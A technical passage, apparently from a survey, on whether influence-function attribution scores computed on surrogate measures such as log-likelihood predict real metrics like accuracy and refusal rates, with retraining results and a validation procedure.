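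The most favourable evidence for surrogates comes from pretraining. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) trained 1,050 language models on 25 text corpora, in 14 sizes and with three random seeds, to test how often small models could predict which of two corpora would give a billion-parameter model higher accuracy. Ranking the corpora by the accuracy of 150-million-parameter models was right for about 80% of pairs, averaged over ten multiple-choice benchmarks. On five of the benchmarks, the probabilities that small models gave to the answers were better predictors than their accuracy. Using such continuous measures made several benchmarks, including MMLU and the programming test HumanEval, more than 80% predictable from 0.01% of the compute.

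If the surrogate and the metric are both normally distributed, a surrogate that orders 80% of pairs correctly has a correlation of about 0.8 with the metric. When this correlation, b, is 0.8, the attribution's correlation with the surrogate must exceed 0.6 to guarantee that its correlation with the metric, c, is positive.

One reason not to carry the figure of 0.8 over to attribution is that a measure can predict accuracy across corpora without being a sensible basis for crediting training examples. On the same five benchmarks, the total probability of all the listed answers, right and wrong, also predicted accuracy well, even though it doesn't show which answer the model prefers. It presumably works because corpora that make the wording of exam answers familiar also tend to teach the subject. Used as the measurement function, this total would credit a training example for making wrong answers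 more likely.

The other reason is that the 25 corpora differ from each other far more than two random halves of one dataset. Suppose the surrogate and accuracy have a correlation of 0.8 across corpora. If the surrogate's standard deviation is only a fifth as large across random subsets, and the unexplained variation in accuracy stays the same, the correlation across subsets is about 0.26. A correlation measured on one collection of training sets therefore doesn't apply to another with a different spread.

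General text loss predicts performance much less well on hard reasoning tasks. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) ranked 18 reasoning models from six families on six difficult benchmarks of mathematics, science, programming and general knowledge.

| Measure used to rank the models | Average rank correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
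| Loss on ordinary web text | 0.36 |
| Loss on expert solutions, weighted by the expert model's probabilities | 0.33 |
| Best single measure, chosen on other benchmarks | 0.54 |
| Combination of three measures | 0.78 |
| Learned combination of 80 measures | 0.81 |

The 80 measures describe a model's word-by-word predictions as it reads an expert solution, such as how often its top choice matches the expert's word. Even the best single measure, which Patel and colleagues chose after seeing all the results, averaged only 0.62 and ranged from 0.43 to 0.81 between benchmarks, so no one surrogate is best on every benchmark.

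These correlations are across models that differ in size and training method, so they are at most a rough guide to the effects of changing one model's data. The combinations are also hard to reuse for attribution, because the measure that Patel and colleagues' procedure picked most often, top-choice agreement with the expert on rare words, has the same zero gradient as accuracy.

### Retraining tests scored on the metric

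A more direct test is to rank training examples by their influence on a surrogate, change the data accordingly, retrain, and measure the metric. Ruis and colleagues ran an early test of this kind on language models in 2024 because they knew of no work showing that influence functions are informative about the accuracy of generated text.

They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 8,000 examples from DROP, a reading test in which the model writes a short answer, and separately on 10,000 examples from RACE, a multiple-choice reading test. For each dataset, they computed each training example's influence on the cross-entropy loss of 50 validation questions, removed the highest-ranked examples and retrained with five seeds. The table gives accuracy on those 50 questions.

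| Test and number of examples removed | Random removal | Gradient dot product | EK-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP, 500 | 61% | 55% | 51% |
| DROP, 1,000 | 60% | 49% | 50% |
| DROP, 2,000 | 57% | 43% | 38% |
| RACE, 1,000 | 85% | 84% | 80% |
| RACE, 2,500 | 81% | 79% | 74% |

Influence on likelihood therefore identified examples that affected accuracy, clearly on DROP and less certainly on RACE. The answers in both tests are short, which is the easiest case for a likelihood surrogate. Both tests also used the same questions for ranking and evaluation, so the effect on new questions is probably smaller.

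Ruis and colleagues also ran the test with GPT-2 and perplexity, which is a transformed version of the loss. Relative to random removal, removing EK-FAC's top 300 examples raised perplexity three times as much as removing the gradient dot product's top 300. On DROP, removing 2,000 examples lowered accuracy by 19 points with EK-FAC and 14 with the dot product, so the better approximation had a much smaller advantage for accuracy. This comparison is only suggestive because training was shorter in the accuracy tests. Ruis and colleagues suggest that this could explain the smaller advantage, since the Hessian matters more over longer training.

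Grammar tests give a similar result. *BLiMP* is a set of sentence pairs, one grammatical and one not, and a model passes a pair if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) trained 270 small models with different groups of data removed to study what they learn about 15 grammatical phenomena from sentences that don't contain them directly. Removing the ones with the highest influence scores lowered accuracy more than removing a random set of the same size. According to the paper, this doesn't show that the scores predict the size of the effect.

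Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, removed training sentences first and then checked whether influence scores identified them. They trained GPT-2 models with and without the sentences that contain a phenomenon or state a fact, and kept only the test items that the full model got right and the other got wrong. To isolate the phenomenon or fact, they also subtracted each sentence's influence on the wrong answer from its influence on the right one. The top-ranked sentences were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the phenomenon or fact itself.

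The results are worse for behaviours that a model expresses in its own words. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied abstention, or declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. Their surrogate was the average log-likelihood of reference responses to 300 such questions, and their metric was the share of new unanswerable questions on which the model abstained. They used EK-FAC to select the 2.5% of fine-tuning examples with the highest influence and the 2.5% with the lowest. They then either deleted the examples, doubled their weight or rewrote their responses, and retrained four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters.

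Deleting or doubling the examples had weak, unstable effects, sometimes in the wrong direction, and other weights did not produce a consistent relationship. Rewriting the same examples, either to abstain or to answer, changed behaviour strongly in the intended direction. Luo and colleagues then repeated the experiment with refusals of harmful requests. The table gives the scores on HarmBench, a standard test of such refusals. Higher scores are safer, and the unmodified model scored 0.841.

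| Change to the selected examples | Highest influence | Lowest influence | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Double the weight | 0.816 | 0.863 | 0.853 |
| Rewrite to encourage refusal | 0.859 | 0.838 | 0.844 |
| Rewrite to discourage refusal | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.631 |

Deleting the highest-influence examples gave the same result as deleting the lowest-influence ones. If the influence scores had predicted the metric, the first deletion would have lowered it and the second would have raised it. Doubling the weight of the highest-influence examples lowered the metric and doubling the weight of the lowest-influence ones raised it, which is the opposite of what the scores predicted, although the differences are small enough to be mostly noise.

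Only the rewrites that discouraged refusal had a large effect on this test, and they worked much better when applied to high-influence examples than to random ones. They did not show this advantage on another set of harmful requests, where the scores were 0.334 for high-influence examples and 0.346 for random ones.

Influence functions may not have failed as badly as the deletions suggest. Luo and colleagues recomputed the influence of the selected examples with their rewritten responses and found a large shift in the intended direction. The model already fits most of the original responses, so their gradients are small, whereas a response that contradicts what the model has learned has a large gradient. The formula therefore predicts a bigger effect for the rewrite, which is easier to detect above the noise. But the changes in abstention alone do not show whether deletion failed because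 the scores mispredicted the log-likelihood or because the log-likelihood did not track the behaviour. Measuring both log-likelihood and abstention in the same retrained models would distinguish these explanations.

### When a mismatched measurement function predicts better

The surrogate closest to the metric is not always the best one, so surrogate error is not the only problem. This happens with image generators. In *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models*, Mlodozeniec, Immer and colleagues (2024) wanted to predict how removing training images would change the probability that a diffusion model generates a given image. That probability is hard to compute, so people often use a lower bound on it, the ELBO. The ELBO and the training loss are both weighted sums of the same terms, one for each noise level the model learns to remove, but the weights differ.

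They retrained models on random halves of the data and recorded the ELBO. Influence scores computed with the training loss predicted the retrained models' ELBO better than scores computed with the ELBO itself, even though the ELBO is the natural choice of measurement function for this. The training-loss scores also predicted the log-probability better.

The researchers examined the terms one at a time to find out why. The influence formula's prediction for a high-noise term often predicted the change in a low-noise term well, sometimes much better than the formula's prediction for the low-noise term itself. The choice of measurement function therefore affects attribution error as well as surrogate error. A surrogate that is further from the metric can give better attributions if the influence formula predicts changes in it more accurately. For instance, if the scores' correlation with the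 surrogate and the surrogate's correlation with the metric are 0.6 and 0.8, in either order, their product is 0.48. This is higher than the 0.3 for a perfect surrogate that the scores predict with a correlation of only 0.3.

This is a reason to test surrogates, but it doesn't justify using any surrogate that happens to work, as CUPID's squared noise prediction shows.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues also found that, with enough training images, the log-probability of a generated image was nearly the same whichever half of the data they removed. When a metric changes this little, no surrogate can help, because there is almost nothing to attribute and a correlation with the metric mostly reflects noise.

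### Why the surrogate and the metric come apart

**Saturated questions.** A surrogate can keep changing on questions whose outcome is no longer in doubt, which is how the ranking reversed in the earlier example with two test questions. The effect on a whole benchmark can be severe. Suppose a model always answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the other 100 are borderline. Across retrained models, let the average log-odds of the easy questions and of the borderline ones vary equally and independently. Accuracy follows only the borderline group, but the average log-odds give it a weight of just 0.1, so their correlation with accuracy is

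0.1 / √(0.9² + 0.1²) = 0.11

If the correlation between the two groups' log-odds is 0.5, the figure rises to 0.58. Surrogates therefore work better when the same data helps with both easy and hard questions. Weighting each question by p(1−p), or leaving out questions that all retrained models get right or all get wrong, removes most of the problem.

**Reference answers.** A surrogate based on worked solutions, such as the one in I-PPO, can miss improvements in the model's own solutions. The likelihood of a reference solution may also rise only because its layout or tone has become more familiar. Xia and colleagues raised this concern about tasks with long answers, and the weak result for expert solutions in Patel and colleagues' comparison is consistent with it.

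A surrogate built from reference responses can also reward too much of a behaviour. When Luo and colleagues rewrote the high-influence examples to encourage refusal, the model's score on XSTest, which includes harmless requests that sound dangerous, fell from 0.52 to 0.25. The likelihood of refusals to harmful requests does not measure whether the model has also started to refuse harmless ones.

For free-form answers, it is better to use the model's own samples, weighted by their centred rewards. For multiple-choice questions, a contrast between right and wrong answers is closer to accuracy than the likelihood of the right answer alone, although raw likelihoods predicted well in *DataDecide*.

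**Large removals.** Influence scores describe the effect of small changes to the training data, but a removal test may delete a quarter of it, as Ruis and colleagues did in their largest test on DROP. With removals that large, the surrogate no longer changes in proportion to the scores, because examples overlap. Xia and colleagues point out that a second copy of a good example should add little, but adding up scores counts it in full.

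The relation between surrogate and metric is also nonlinear. Like earlier researchers, Magnusson and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to convert loss into accuracy. Accuracy barely changes with loss near either end of such a curve but changes quickly in the middle. A surrogate can therefore track the metric well for one size of data removal and badly for another.

Large removals also tend to raise the loss in a way that the attribution scores don't predict. Mlodozeniec and colleagues' influence functions predicted that removing some groups of images would raise the loss on a generated image and removing others would lower it, but removal nearly always raised it. This is harmless in the LDS, where all the subsets have the same size, but it would mislead anyone who compared a model retrained after a removal with the full-data model.

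### Checking an attribution against the metric

Retraining on random subsets can measure both errors at once. An ordinary LDS test already includes most of this work, and recording a second quantity takes only one more evaluation per model.

1. Fix the metric, including the decoding settings, and choose one or more surrogates. Compute the attribution scores for each surrogate.
2. Retrain on random subsets as for an LDS test, using several seeds for each subset.
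3. Measure the surrogate and the metric for every model on the same questions, and average each over the seeds.
4. Report three correlations across the subsets: prediction (the summed scores) with surrogate, surrogate with metric, and prediction with metric.

The third correlation is the one that matters, and the other two help explain it.

| Prediction with surrogate | Surrogate with metric | Prediction with metric | What to do |
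|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Low | Change the surrogate, reweight the questions or estimate the metric's gradient from samples |
| Low | High | Low | Use a more accurate attribution method, or average over more models |
| Low | Low | High | Repeat with new subsets, because the agreement may be luck |
| High | High | High | Go on to a removal test |

With 100 subsets, a measured correlation of 0.3 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.11 to 0.47, so a small difference between two surrogates is weak evidence that one is better. Noise in the metric also lowers the correlations. If half the variance in average accuracy between subsets comes from the random seeds, even a perfect prediction of the data's effect would reach a correlation of only about 0.71. When random subsets barely differ in overall accuracy, as in the CIFAR-100 experiments, correlations for individual questions can usefully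 supplement the overall correlation, although averaging them ignores how much weight each question gets.

Differences between random seeds can also inflate the correlation between surrogate and metric. Some seeds produce better models, with lower loss and higher accuracy, so the two can be correlated even if they respond differently to the data. To check for this, one can average the surrogate over half of the seeds for each training subset and the metric over the other half. If the correlation falls by much more than the smaller number of seeds would explain, much of it came from differences between seeds.

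Tests on random subsets measure whether the scores predict the effects of typical changes to the training data, but people usually want to act on the highest-ranked examples. To test those, one can compare the effect of removing them with the effect of removing random examples. This comparison needs several seeds and several random sets, each with about as much text as the ranked set. It also helps to remove the lowest-ranked examples, which should move the metric the other way relative to random removal if the ranking is valid. Some of the test questions should be new, so that the result doesn't depend on the questions used to produce the ranking.

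Measuring the surrogate as well as the metric in this test makes a failure easier to interpret. If removing the top examples changes the surrogate more than random removal does but doesn't change the metric, the surrogate is a poor substitute for the metric, at least for removals of that size. If neither changes more than under random removal, the attribution scores may be wrong, or the behaviour may depend on nearly all the data equally, as most of the broad assistant behaviours in Rosser and Lee's study seemed to. Repeating the test with two or three removal sizes helps to tell whether the effect was too small to detect or the removal was too large for the scores to predict its effect.
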